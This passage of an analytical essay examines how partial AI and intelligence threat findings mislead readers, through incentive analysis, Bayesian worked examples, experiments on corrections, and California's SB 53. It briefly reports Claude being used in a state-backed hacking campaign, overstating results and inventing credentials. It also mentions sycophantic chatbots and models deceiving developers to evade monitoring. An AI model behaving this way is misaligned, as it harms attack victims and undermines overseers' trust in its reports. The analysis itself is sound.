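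Kaufmann had listed the post-September 11 atmosphere as one of the causes, so he and Krebs differ mainly over how much it mattered. One war cannot settle that, and nobody knows how voters would have reacted if they had seen the dissents before the invasion.

### What do opponents of a policy gain?

The historian Michael Warner thinks scholars have concentrated too much on leaders and analysts. Opponents of a policy can also use intelligence to their advantage by obtaining a finding that seems to contradict the government and publicising the discrepancy.

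Warner's main case is the request for the 2002 Iraq estimate, which Senator Richard Durbin, a Democrat, made on 9 September, the day after the story about the tubes appeared. The CIA's director, George Tenet, thought a new estimate unnecessary, and the drafters built it largely from 12 earlier publications. Warner suggests that critics may have wanted the estimate less for its contents than to show that the president had chosen a policy before consulting the intelligence. Democratic senators then persuaded Tenet to declassify a few extra sentences and gave them to the press almost immediately. The resulting stories implied that an American attack would make Saddam more likely to use his weapons.

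Warner offers this only as a hypothesis. He concedes that Congress was about to vote on a war and had a duty to ask for the evidence, which is the best objection to his hypothesis. The senators may have wanted both the facts and a partisan advantage. The public white paper had left out some of the language they sought to release, so even a partisan disclosure gave the public a fuller account.

The Cato Institute's *Alarums and Excursions* attributes threat inflation in general to interest groups. Confronting threats greatly benefits a few organisations, while the burden is spread so thinly that hardly anyone organises against it. AI differs because some rich, well-organised groups stand to lose from public alarm, so we can expect exaggerated reassurance as well.

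### Governments and legislators

Governments benefit from alarming the public when they want money, new powers or restrictions on a foreign rival, and from reassuring it when they want to protect domestic industry or show that a policy is working. In September 2025 the US Commerce Department did both in the same announcement.

NIST's testing centre, CAISI, compared three models from China's DeepSeek with four from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. The American models did better on almost all of them, and the best one solved over 20% more tasks than DeepSeek's best, according to the trade site GovCon Exec. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* also listed censorship and weaker security as possible risks to developers, consumers and national security.

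Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick summarized CAISI's findings as "American AI dominates". MLex's *DeepSeek models bring security, censorship risks, US CAISI analysis finds* (2025) quoted him as adding that DeepSeek's weakness "shows why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". A performance gap is a reason to buy a different product, but it does not show that foreign AI is dangerous. The security results were a better basis for a warning, though only about DeepSeek, because tests of one Chinese company provide no evidence about French or Canadian AI. The tests also did not cover DeepSeek's new V3.2 model, as Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* pointed out.

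MeriTalk's headline, *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags*, then presented the secretary's word "dominates" as CAISI's finding, though the article quoted the more careful phrase "across almost every benchmark". In June 2026, Senator Ted Budd (2026) cited the evaluation in a letter about CAISI, copied to Lutnick and the head of the NSA, but his footnote referred to NIST's news announcement rather than the evaluation itself.

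Rival agencies frame findings to suit their own work. Pozen quotes Stansfield Turner, a former CIA director, who wrote that the Pentagon leaked mainly to sell its programmes and the State Department leaked when forced into a policy its people disliked. Control of CAISI was in dispute in 2026, so any agency that wanted a role in AI testing had reason to stress the dangers it knew most about. The two encryption statements of December 2026 also suited their issuers. The NSA needed network operators to act, so urgency helped it, while the White House had more to lose from a panic.

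Legislators who release partial findings gain attention and support for their bills. Senator Mark Warner was arguing for mandatory testing when he repeated the general's remark about Mythos. A legislator who opposes regulation has the same incentive to quote a test that a model failed. Legislators on either side may have attended classified briefings, which gives their summaries weight and makes them hard to check.

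### AI companies

An AI company gains from alarm because a dangerous model sounds powerful and giving the warning makes the company look responsible. Reassurance helps it keep customers and avoid lawsuits or restrictions. Reports on misuse can both alarm and reassure, since they describe frightening attacks that the company has already stopped.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. It estimated that the model had done 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in only for a handful of important decisions. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces (such as network addresses and file fingerprints) that let defenders look for the same intruder in their own systems. Without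 these traces or the underlying logs, outsiders could not confirm who the attackers were or tell what the 80 to 90% measured. A model could perform most of the steps in an attack even if people made all the important decisions.

The complaint showed that the report was hard to verify, not that it was wrong. Anthropic also disclosed that Claude had overstated its findings and sometimes made up login details. A company that only wanted to advertise its model's power would probably have left this out.

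In September 2026 Anthropic released a much longer collection of cases, 154 pages according to the Hungarian news site 444. *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) cautions that the cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel the company had found. Anthropic had stopped the activity in every case. Only one case involved its most powerful models, Fable and Mythos, and that was illicit distillation, in which someone trains a model on another model's outputs. This was reassuring about the newest models, though people had also had less time and opportunity to misuse them.

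An Associated Press story carried by the radio station WDBO quoted the caveat and described some of the blocked work as research that could have led to biological weapons. Financial Express left the caveat out and wrote that people had allegedly used Claude "to develop biological weapons". Anthropic itself was not sure what the scientists intended, so it withheld the names of the research institutes and countries, 444 reported. One scientist had used Claude on a grant proposal to study chikungunya, a virus spread by mosquitoes. Such work can lead to a vaccine or a weapon, but the plan to do it at a military institute worried Anthropic.

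Anthropic generalised from its cases too. CyberScoop opened its article by attributing to the report the claim that AI had removed the skill advantage of state hackers over lone criminals. A few remarkable cases can show that some lone criminals now do what only states used to do, but they can't show how many. Anthropic had gone further in its August 2025 threat report, writing that its case studies "likely reflect consistent patterns of behaviour" across all frontier models, although it had seen only the misuse of its own.

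A study that Anthropic published in June 2026 was better evidence for a general claim because it looked for patterns across a whole set of malicious users, though it too could include only those the company had caught. It contained 13,873 observations of malicious activity, according to Anthropic's technical version. According to Anthropic's summary, the least skilled users employed about 16 distinct attack techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, so the number of techniques was no longer a good indicator of a user's skill.

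Financial Express noted that the September report came out in the same week that Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, and shortly before a planned share sale. Coxon announced his departure two days before publication, too late to have prompted a report of that length. The share sale gave Anthropic a more plausible reason to appear both powerful and careful, but the company would have had a similar reason in almost any other month of 2026.

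### Competitors and security vendors

A competitor gains when a finding makes a rival look reckless, dishonest or weak. Anthropic's September report covered distillation alongside weapons and surveillance, and Anthropic named the Chinese companies Moonshot and DeepSeek among those it accused of copying its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. Copying may create a security risk if the copy lacks the original's safeguards. It also hurts Anthropic commercially, and reporting it alongside biological misuse makes it sound more like a public danger.

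Security vendors sell protection, so they usually gain from alarm. In 2025 researchers from MIT's business school and a security company, Safe Security, published a working paper that attributed about 80% of recent ransomware attacks to AI. (In a ransomware attack, criminals lock or steal a victim's files and demand payment.) The paper counted attacks by groups it classed as users of AI, so a gang that once used a chatbot to translate an email could have all its attacks counted, even if AI had no part in them. The figure still sounded solid because it came from more than 2,800 incidents.

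Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher who follows these gangs, objected that the paper had labelled nearly every major gang an AI user without evidence. MIT withdrew the paper from its website. The withdrawal shows only that this paper could not establish the true share, not that the share is low.

### Safety advocates and sceptics

Safety advocates gain attention, donations and support for regulation when a danger looks urgent. Some are insiders, whose access makes people take them seriously. When Coxon left Anthropic, he warned that AI was likely to kill everyone by the end of the decade. He gave up a job at a company about to sell shares, which suggests he was sincere but does not show that his forecast was accurate. He may also have relied mainly on arguments that outsiders already know, in which case his access gives his warning little extra weight.

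Sceptics benefit when a warning looks like marketing, and some have commercial interests of their own. After Anthropic's November 2025 espionage report, Senator Chris Murphy called for urgent regulation of AI. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told him that he was being played by companies that wanted rules to eliminate openly released models. LeCun was reasonable to suspect Anthropic's motives, but Meta had released many open models itself, so readers had as much reason to suspect his. They could not tell from either company's motives whether the attack had happened as Anthropic described.

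### When nobody knows who is speaking

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic faced serious risks from Chinese and other state hackers. Two unnamed people told the newspaper that both companies were at or just below level 3 on a five-level security scale from the RAND Corporation, a research institute. In a story carried by Daily Sabah, Reuters said that it could not verify this and that neither company immediately responded.

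RAND designed level 3 to stop criminal gangs and insiders. Stopping the most capable states requires level 4 for their routine operations and level 5 for their highest-priority ones. If the ratings are right, the companies' exposure to state hackers follows almost directly from RAND's definitions. Readers did not learn who had made the assessments, when, or which requirements the companies had missed.

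The sources could have been security staff who wanted a bigger budget, officials who wanted stricter rules, or worried employees with nothing to gain. Sagar's question of whom the story helps therefore has too many possible answers to identify the sources. The Reuters story also mentioned the NSA's encryption warning from two days earlier, which was a separate matter, since a company can use sound encryption and still guard its models badly, or vice versa.

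### Recurring techniques

These examples share a few ways of making part of a finding seem like more than it is.

| Technique | Example | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping a qualifier | Research that could have led to biological weapons became the development of biological weapons | How sure were the people who did the work? |
| Giving the worst case as typical | Anthropic drew a general conclusion about hackers' skills from its most notable cases | Out of how many cases, and how did someone choose these? |
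| Merging two findings | Lutnick ran together DeepSeek's lower scores and the danger of foreign AI | Would either finding support the conclusion alone? |
| Choosing the date | "American AI dominates" rested on tests that left out DeepSeek's newest model | What has changed since the test? |
| Stretching a category | The ransomware paper counted every attack by a gang it classed as an AI user | What is the least that would count? |
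| Borrowing authority | A headline credited CAISI with the commerce secretary's word | Who actually wrote this sentence? |

The same techniques can produce reassurance. A company that cites last year's test of a model it has since upgraded has chosen its date.

### How to test the claim itself

A speaker's interest in a claim is a good reason to check it, but doesn't show whether it is true. The Air Force gained from its high estimates of Soviet missiles, which were wrong. The critics who publicised the Iraq dissents also gained, but they were largely right.

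Jervis's argument about the CIA suggests one way to check whether an interest produced a finding. Such a finding should change when the interest does, so it helps to look for agreement from people with the opposite interest, or for results that embarrass the speaker. The CAISI evaluation does fairly well on this test as a measure of performance, because the testers reported that the American models had not won everywhere. The test is weaker when everyone relies on the same source. Several foreign services may have agreed about Iraq because they had heard similar reports or made similar assumptions.

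Kaufmann's test for double standards is useful for checking both sides of the argument about AI. Someone who rejects the espionage report because Anthropic published no logs should also reject an unsupported assurance that a model is safe. Similarly, if two anonymous sources are enough to convince someone that security is poor, that person should give the same weight to two who call it excellent.

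Most claims also imply something an investigator could count. To check the ransomware figure, investigators could draw a random sample of attacks and decide in advance which traces of AI would qualify, such as generated code or messages. They could then report the share of attacks with such traces, the share without them, and the share where nobody could tell. The last share might well be the largest, because a criminal who used AI to polish an email leaves little sign of it. For the espionage report, someone with access to the logs could separately count the steps the model carried out and the decisions people made. To check the RAND ratings, investigators would need a list of the requirements each company had met by a given date, and much of it might be too useful to attackers to publish.

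## Why do partial findings mislead, and do corrections work?

Most readers see only the part of a finding that became public, and they can't carry out the checks that an investigator with full access could. That part can mislead them even if every word is true. How much they should learn from it depends on what the other tests found and how someone chose the part they saw. Economists have worked out when readers can allow for that choice. Psychologists and political scientists have tested how people respond to secret information and how well corrections work.

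### One alarm out of 20

Suppose an evaluator runs 20 independent tests on a new AI model. Each test raises an alarm 50% of the time if the model is dangerous, and 5% of the time if it is safe. Experience with similar models suggests a 10% chance that this one is dangerous. Someone then leaks that a test raised an alarm and says nothing about the other 19.

Among 1,000 such models, 100 would be dangerous and 900 safe. A reader who thinks the evaluator ran only one test would expect that test to raise an alarm for 50 of the dangerous models and 45 of the safe ones. Of those 95 models, 50 are dangerous, so an alarm raises the reader's estimate of the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to about 53%.

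A reader who knows that there were 20 tests, and that at least one raised an alarm, should react much less. A dangerous model has only about a one-in-a-million chance of passing all 20 (0.5 multiplied by itself 20 times), so practically all 100 dangerous models would set off at least one alarm. A safe model passes any one test 95% of the time, but passes all 20 only 36% of the time (0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times), so about 577 of the 900 safe models would set off at least one false alarm. Of the 677 models that set off an alarm, only 100, or about 15%, are dangerous.

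Both calculations apply Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

chance of danger = 0.1*a* / (0.1*a* + 0.9*b*)

Here *a* is the probability of the reported result if the model is dangerous, and *b* is the probability if it is safe. For an alarm from a single test, *a* is 0.5 and *b* is 0.05. For at least one alarm in 20 tests, *a* is almost 1 and *b* is 0.64. A reader who sees the whole record can use the same formula to get the right estimate.

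| What the reader knows | Chance that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10% |
| One alarm, apparently from the only test | 53% |
| At least one alarm in 20 tests | 15% |
| Exactly one alarm in 20 tests | About 1 in 180,000 |
| Exactly five alarms in 20 tests | 42% |
| Exactly six alarms in 20 tests | 93% |

A dangerous model would set off about ten alarms on average, so a single alarm with 19 passes is very strong evidence of safety. The leak was true but misled the reader. The evaluator could have prevented this by publishing just the number of tests and alarms, which wouldn't help an attacker much.

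The 53% estimate would be correct if the leaker had picked one test at random before seeing any results. It is wrong if the leaker looked through all 20 results and picked an alarm. A reader therefore needs to know how the leaker chose the result as well as how many results there were.

Reassuring results mislead in the same way. If a company announces that its model passed a test, a reader who thinks there was only one test should lower their estimate of the chance that the model is dangerous from 10% to about 5.5%. But almost every model, safe or dangerous, will pass at least one of 20 tests, so a reader who knows the company could choose which result to announce should stay at 10%.

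Real tests are rarely independent, which makes the calculation harder. If all 20 rely on the same faulty scoring program, one false alarm will usually come with others. In the extreme case, the tests always agree and amount to a single test, so 53% is right after all. Readers also seldom know the error rates. The British institute's report on Claude Mythos gave no threshold for danger, so an outsider could not tell what counted as a false alarm.

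### How sceptical readers can force disclosure

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that readers can sometimes learn everything a self-interested sender knows by assuming the worst about whatever it withholds. In their models the sender can stay silent but can't lie, because others can verify any evidence it shows.

Suppose an auditor gives every AI company a safety score from 1 to 5, with each score equally common, and customers pay more for a model they think is safer. If no company published its score, customers would assume the average of 3, so companies with a 4 or a 5 would gain by publishing. Customers would realise that the silent companies had a 1, 2 or 3, averaging 2, so companies with a 3 would publish too. The average among the silent companies would fall to 1.5, and those with a 2 would publish. Only companies with a 1 would have nothing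 to gain, and customers would infer their score from their silence. Economists call this process unravelling.

A very sceptical reader could apply the same reasoning to the leaked alarm. A leaker who wanted to frighten people and had every result would also have leaked any second alarm. The reader could infer that the other 19 tests found nothing and conclude that the model was almost certainly safe, the opposite of what the leaker wanted. Unravelling also explains why AI companies that deny one rumour about encryption find it harder to stay silent about the next.

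The result depends on several conditions that threat findings often do not meet. The evidence has to be checkable, and *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026) found that research on AI in geopolitical analysis, where mistakes can do serious harm, lacks a shared method of evaluation that outsiders can inspect. It also found weak incentives to disclose, because governments want to hide where they use AI and developers face commercial and contractual pressure to hide its failures. Publication has to carry little risk, but details of a dangerous finding may help an attacker. Readers also have to know what the sender wants them to believe. They did not know this about the anonymous sources who rated the security of OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026, so they could not guess which facts those sources had left out.

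### When nobody knows what the sender has

In 1985 the accounting theorist Ronald Dye showed that unravelling can stop early even if everyone is rational. He considered a manager who may have private information about a company. Investors can't tell a manager who has nothing to report from one who is hiding bad news, and a manager with nothing to report can't prove it.

Suppose that 50 of 100 companies never had a safety audit. Their models are as good as anyone else's, so their true safety scores would average 3. The other 50 had audits, with ten companies at each score from 1 to 5. If the companies that scored 1 or 2 stay silent, there are 70 silent companies, and their average score is (50 × 3 + 10 × 1 + 10 × 2) / 70, or about 2.6. Audited companies that scored 2 or lower therefore do better by staying silent, and those that scored 3 or higher do better by publishing. No company has a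 reason to change course, so the 20 bad results stay hidden.

Customers make the best estimate they can and are right on average, but they overrate the companies with bad results and underrate those that never had an audit. If only ten of the 100 companies had no audit, silence would look more suspicious. Companies that scored 2 would then publish, and the only audited companies still hiding their results would be those that scored 1. So if customers know which companies have had an audit, that can lead companies to publish their results even when nobody forces them to.

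Official secrecy gives those who hold a finding more innocent reasons to stay silent. When the NSA declined to comment on the Mythos test, it might have been hiding a serious break-in, protecting the details of a minor one, or following its usual practice. An agency that always refuses to comment reveals nothing by refusing again, but it also cannot reassure people when it has good news.

### What happens in the laboratory

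Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested unravelling with a two-player game. The sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could show it to the receiver or stay silent. The sender earned more when the receiver guessed high, and the receiver earned more by guessing accurately. Both knew that the sender always had a number, so Dye's excuse for silence didn't apply. In theory, senders should have revealed every number except perhaps the lowest.

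Senders showed high numbers and withheld low ones. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence and guessed too high. Senders withheld low numbers because they expected receivers to react this way. How much they withheld closely matched those expectations, which were accurate on average.

The receivers were too trusting when they did not get repeated feedback on their guesses. An article on VoxEU, a site where economists summarise research, concluded that policymakers should help customers understand "the sound of silence". Readers of threat assessments get very little feedback. Americans waited about four years to learn that the 1957 forecasts about Soviet missiles were wrong, and they may never learn exactly what Mythos did to the government's classified systems.

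The game was much simpler than a leak. Senders always wanted a high guess, so the experiment resembles a company hiding a bad safety result more closely than an official hiding a reassuring one. People may be either more or less suspicious of someone trying to frighten them. Readers of a real leak can also find rival accounts, which may supply the missing results or just another biased selection.

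### Two AI labs with private warnings

AI developers also have to judge each other's warnings, and they have commercial reasons to doubt them, because a lab that persuades its rival to slow down may take the lead. The 2026 paper *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* examines this problem with two competing labs, each with a private system for detecting imminent danger. Each lab decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show the other its evidence.

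The model has two main results. The first is what the paper calls a hysteresis trap, in which labs set too high a risk threshold for acting because they fear losing their place in the race. Even a compelling warning then fails to produce joint action on safety. The second is that a lab can undermine trust in any evidence the labs share if it discloses selectively to make a warning sound more severe.

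Leaving out less dramatic results can make a true warning less convincing. Suppose a lab's model is dangerous and sets off ten alarms in the 20 tests, but the lab shows its rival only the most frightening one. The rival suspects that the lab chose it from a large set, so its estimate of the danger rises only to 15%. The full record would have made the rival practically certain of the danger.

In the model, a warning is most credible when the rival is nearly able to verify the evidence itself. Presumably the sender then has less to gain from exaggerating, because the rival would soon find out. But this makes early warnings hard to believe when they would be most useful, which is when one lab is well ahead and sees a danger that nobody else can yet test for. Anthropic and OpenAI's warning about encryption was more credible because each lab had found weaknesses separately.

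The paper also uses the model to assess how easily labs could game existing warning systems. It offers a simplified procedure for scoring a warning, based on a published safety case for scheming. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, and scheming means an AI secretly pursuing aims its developers did not intend.

A warning might change little even if both labs believe it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which almost all the reward goes to the first lab to develop artificial general intelligence. A limited disaster makes the labs more worried, but each still loses nearly everything by coming second. They may even speed up, depending on what they believe about their rivals. The disaster slows the race only if it leads to rules that change the rewards, such as liability for harm or agreements to share the profits.

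Better monitoring does not always help either. In *Import AI 468*, Anthropic co-founder Clark's newsletter describes another model, *Racing to Ruin*, in which two firms approach a disaster that would destroy both their businesses. If each can quickly see whether the other has stopped, each is tempted to wait for the other to stop first. With moderate trust, faster monitoring can therefore make an early stop less likely, until it becomes fast enough to enforce one. Two rational firms will probably stop if trust is high, but never if it is low.

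The results of these models depend on assumed incentives, and real labs may behave differently. The models also concern different kinds of information. A lab may be able to verify that a rival has stopped training an AI model without believing the rival's evidence that it was dangerous.

### Do people trust information more because it is secret?

*The Secrecy Heuristic*, by Travers, Van Boven and Judd, reports three experiments in which people treated secrecy as a sign of quality. In one, participants gave more weight to secret than to public information when making recommendations about foreign political candidates. In another, participants judged documents attributed to the State Department and the National Security Council to be of higher quality when the documents were secret.

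In The New York Times' *Do You Wanna Know a Secret?*, Van Boven and Judd described two genuine policy papers from 1995 about whether the United States should intervene to stop a sale of fighter jets between other countries. The government had already released both under freedom-of-information law. People rated the same information as more accurate and reliable when it was labeled secret, and they thought decisions based on it were wiser.

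It is reasonable to expect secret information to be better, because spies and satellites can discover things that newspapers can't, and governments have less reason to hide what everyone knows. But governments often classify information to protect a source or a negotiating position, and that is not evidence that a claim is right. In 2002, readers who heard that secret intelligence supported the claims about Iraq's weapons could have taken the secrecy as a reason to believe them, although it was also hiding the dissents.

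Leaks and anonymous briefings seem to benefit in a similar way. *Hacking the discourse*, a working paper prompted by the leaked emails of the 2016 American election, reports an online experiment in which people generally found leaked emails more credible than other political information from anonymous sources. One reason may be that an email looks like something its author never meant the public to see. But a leaker can choose which emails to release, or alter them before releasing them.

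*Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) tested statements about covert military action in two survey experiments with nationally representative samples. Statements from unnamed officials raised support for the action more than attributable ones did. The effect came from what people inferred about the action's chances of success, not from their politics or the source's. This fits Pozen's account of why governments plant stories. It also suggests that a planted story can be more persuasive than an open statement, although it gives people less to check.

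Politics mattered more in other experiments. Sparks and Hutchens, in *Leaking Trust*, used a leak from the US Supreme Court as their main example and varied whether liberal and conservative participants read a liberal or a conservative argument. Participants' ideology affected their reactions more than any general approval of openness did. *Cheerleading in Cyberspace*, which studied whether Americans believe claims about who carried out a cyberattack, also found political polarisation, especially over the threat from Russia.

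These differences make sense if people use whatever clues they have. Most readers have little except an official's hint to help them judge a covert operation in an unfamiliar country, but they already have loyalties that affect how they judge a Supreme Court leak or a claim about Russia.

### Do corrections backfire?

For several years, many journalists and fact-checkers worried that correcting a false belief might strengthen it. The worry came largely from a 2010 study by the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler. They gave students a mock news article in which President Bush suggested that Iraq had posed a weapons threat. Some versions added a correction describing the official American finding that Iraq had no weapons stockpiles or active weapons programme before the invasion.

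Among the 97 non-conservative students, the share who believed that Iraq had such weapons fell from 22% without the correction to 13% with it. Among the 33 conservatives, it rose from 32% to 64%. Nyhan and Reifler called this a backfire effect.

The large rise among conservatives comes from very few people. If about half of the 33 saw each version, five or six people answering differently would account for it. When Nyhan and Reifler ran another experiment on Iraq with different wording, the correction made conservatives' beliefs more accurate.

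Wood and Porter (2019), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, looked for the effect on a much larger scale, in five experiments with more than 10,100 participants. They tested corrections on 52 issues, including the original article about Iraqi weapons, and chose polarised political issues on which a backfire seemed most likely. None of the corrections backfired, and participants generally moved towards the facts even when the facts were awkward for their own side.

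This is much stronger evidence than the original result, though it can't rule out a backfire in some unusual group or setting. Later work suggests that unreliable survey questions may explain why some studies find the effect and others don't. If people's answers to a question change from week to week for no particular reason, some people will seem to believe the false claim more strongly after a correction.

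Corrections that do not backfire can still be weak. *How to Unring the Bell* (Walter and Murphy, 2018) combined 65 studies with 23,604 participants and measured the effect of corrections on belief as a correlation, where 0 means no effect and 1 means the correction completely determined what people believed. The average effect was moderate, at 0.35, but it was only 0.15 for political subjects.

In two of their other comparisons, corrections worked better on false claims that researchers had invented for the study (0.48) than on ones already circulating (0.14), and much better when they gave people a coherent alternative explanation (0.55) than when they relied on the credibility of a source (0.14). An official who says only that a leaked claim is "flat-out wrong" is using the weaker method. It would probably work better to explain that the test took place on an authorised network, with certain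 tools, and that someone later confused it with a real attack.

Timing may also matter. Experiments on claims of voter fraud in the United States and Brazil compared having credible sources vouch for an election with prebunking, which means warning people about false claims they might hear and explaining how officials keep elections secure. Both reduced belief in fraud, but the effects of prebunking were greater over time. In a further American experiment, prebunking worked only without the opening warning about misinformation, so the useful part seems to have been the new facts. If this applies to AI tests, evaluators might do more good by explaining in advance how a test works than by warning people about leaks.

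### What remains after a correction?

The effect of a correction can fade. Swire-Thompson, Dobbs and colleagues (2022) found in *Memory failure predicts belief regression after the correction of misinformation* that people update their beliefs extremely well at first, but the change rarely lasts. People who forget the correction tend to drift back towards the false claim. A survey taken on the day of a correction can therefore make it look more effective than it will be a month later.

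Some effects persist even among people who accept the correction. *Belief Echoes* (Thorson, 2016) reports three experiments in which negative political information continued to shape attitudes after it was effectively discredited. This happened even when the correction came immediately, which is normally the best a fact-checker can hope for. Thorson calls these remaining effects belief echoes. They can arise automatically, as when a bad first impression lingers, or through conscious reasoning, as when someone decides there must have been some reason for the accusation.

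Cohen, Halewicz and colleagues, in *Continued influence of false accusations in forming impressions of political candidates*, found a similar effect in two experiments with 437 and 517 participants. People rated fictional politicians, then read mock social media posts about them. Uncorrected accusations lowered the politicians' ratings by about 1.3 standard deviations, a very large drop. False accusations still influenced people's impressions after a correction.

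van Huijstee, Vermeulen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Corrections (Partly) Fail*, propose an explanation based on what people infer from a claim. Someone who reads that a politician took a bribe may conclude that the politician is corrupt. A correction withdraws the bribe, but the broader conclusion is now a separate belief, and the reader may not go back and withdraw that too. They tested the idea in two experiments, the first with 263 American adults.

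The same could happen with a technology. A reader might hear that Mythos broke into almost all of the government's classified systems and conclude that nobody can defend a computer against AI. Learning that it was an authorised test would correct the reader's view of the incident, but not necessarily the broader conclusion. That conclusion might also be partly true for other reasons, so keeping it is not always a mistake.

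### What happens when governments publish intelligence?

Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the American and British governments published intelligence about its plans. They hoped to discredit Russia's excuses for war before it could use them. The campaign did not deter the invasion, but *Public intelligence as a strategic tool*, a qualitative study, reports that it significantly influenced public debate and that disclosure can effectively counter disinformation.

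The campaign is hard to evaluate because the invasion showed people that the warnings were right, and it is unclear how many had believed them beforehand. There is also no similar country where the governments said nothing to use as a comparison. Justwan, Baumgaertner and Berejikian (2026), in *The causes and consequences of public misperceptions*, had a better opportunity because they ran the first of two survey experiments on 24 February 2022, the day of the invasion. But they tested whether American political leaders could fact-check Russia's justifications for the war, which is not quite the same as testing whether people believe newly released intelligence.

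Independent evidence can reduce the public's reliance on a government's word. Lin-Greenberg and Milonopoulos (2021) argue in *Private Eyes in the Sky* that companies and other organisations with access to commercial satellites can now check official claims and decide for themselves what to publish. Before the invasion of Ukraine, anyone could look at commercial satellite photographs of Russian troops gathering near the border, which companies could take without Russia's permission. Outside testers might provide similar evidence about AI, but only if they can use the model, and they usually need the developer's permission to test one that is unreleased.

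### How far do these results apply to AI findings?

None of these experiments gave people a leaked test of an AI model and then a correction. The closest is *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), which studied people talking to a sycophantic chatbot, one that flattered them or agreed with them too readily. Participants saw either no label or a banner throughout the conversation saying that they were using AI, that the AI was sycophantic, or that it was sycophantic and how this might affect them.

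The basic AI label made no clear difference to people's opinion of the chatbot. The two labels that mentioned sycophancy lowered several ratings, including trust and objectivity, but only by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, and they did little to change how much the chatbot's advice influenced people. Similarly, a caveat on an AI finding might make readers trust the source slightly less without much changing what they conclude. The analogy is loose, though, because unlike a news story, a chatbot can keep persuading someone as they talk.

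The theory of unravelling carries over best because it depends on what senders and readers know and want, not on the subject. Outsiders can also check its conditions by asking whether a company has confirmed that it ran a test and whether anyone else can verify the result. The 20-test calculation also applies to any set of tests, though it needs realistic error rates and an allowance for tests that tend to fail together.

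Results about corrections are harder to apply to claims about AI. In most of these experiments, the claim was entirely false and the researchers knew it. Claims about AI are more often missing a condition or a level of confidence, and the people correcting them may be anonymous or guessing. The officials who corrected Senator Warner's remark about Mythos never said that Mythos had failed to break in. Readers might reasonably change their minds less after such a correction than after a clear retraction, so a small change would not prove they were stubborn.

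On the other hand, most people have not yet tied their political identity to a particular model's hacking ability, so a new claim about that ability may at first resemble the invented claims in Walter and Murphy's studies, which were easier to correct. Corrections could become harder as AI becomes an ordinary partisan issue.

Researchers could adapt an existing design. Harris and Lin-Greenberg (2024) showed 1,511 American adults an invented leak of a US intelligence assessment, which judged with high confidence that Russia had supplied chemical weapons to Syria, and asked how likely this was to be true. They wanted to compare a picture of the document with the same words in plain text, so everyone saw the same judgments and level of confidence.

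To study how people respond to partial AI findings, researchers could show one group a leaked alarming result alone, show a second group the same result with its test conditions, and show a third the results of all 20 tests. Some people in the first group would later receive the missing information as a correction. The researchers could ask everyone how likely the model was to be dangerous, immediately and a month later, and compare their answers with the probability given by Bayes' rule. The study would ideally include officials and security managers as well as the general public, because officials and managers make many of the decisions and may know enough to ask about the other 19 tests.

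## What must AI companies disclose, and what may they withhold?

The law now offers some help to readers who want to know about the other 19 tests. Since January 2026, California has required the developers of the most powerful AI models to publish certain safety documents and to send others to the state in confidence. New York's and Illinois's laws take effect at the start of 2027, and the European Union has a code of practice that covers many of the same subjects. None of the four requires a company to publish every test result, so what outsiders learn depends largely on how the company summarises its results and who, if anyone, sees the originals.

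### California's SB 53

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader safety bill and convened a working group to suggest a new approach (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, 2025). The California Legislature passed *SB 53* a year later. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its main duties apply to large developers, those with annual revenues above $500 million.

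A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it will assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including risks from models that only its own staff use. Under the law, a risk is catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage. If the developer materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

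Developers must also publish a transparency report when they release a new model or substantially modify an old one. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the report's contents, which include the model's intended uses and summaries of the company's risk assessments, their results and the role of any outside evaluators. Under the statute, only large developers must include the summaries. These developers can put the summaries in a system card, the report a company publishes with a model to describe its abilities, tests and safeguards.

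A company can choose what to mention in a summary, but the law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. A company would be taking a legal risk if it ran 20 tests, ten of them raised alarms, and it announced only that its model had passed. If only one test had raised an alarm, the company could probably call its results "broadly reassuring" without that risk, and the description might well be accurate.

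Other information goes only to the state. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The public can't obtain these reports through a records request, but the office will publish an anonymised annual summary from 2027.

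The definition of an incident is narrow. The theft of a model, or a loss of control over one, counts only if it leads to death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get round monitoring can also count, but not if it does so in a test designed to provoke that behaviour. A test result showing that a model can break into company networks is not an incident, so the public would learn of it only through the summaries in the transparency report.

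Companies may remove passages from the documents they publish if necessary to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. They must also keep the original for five years, so an investigator can later compare it with the published version. But they don't have to send the original to anyone when they publish, so nobody routinely checks whether a redaction was justified.

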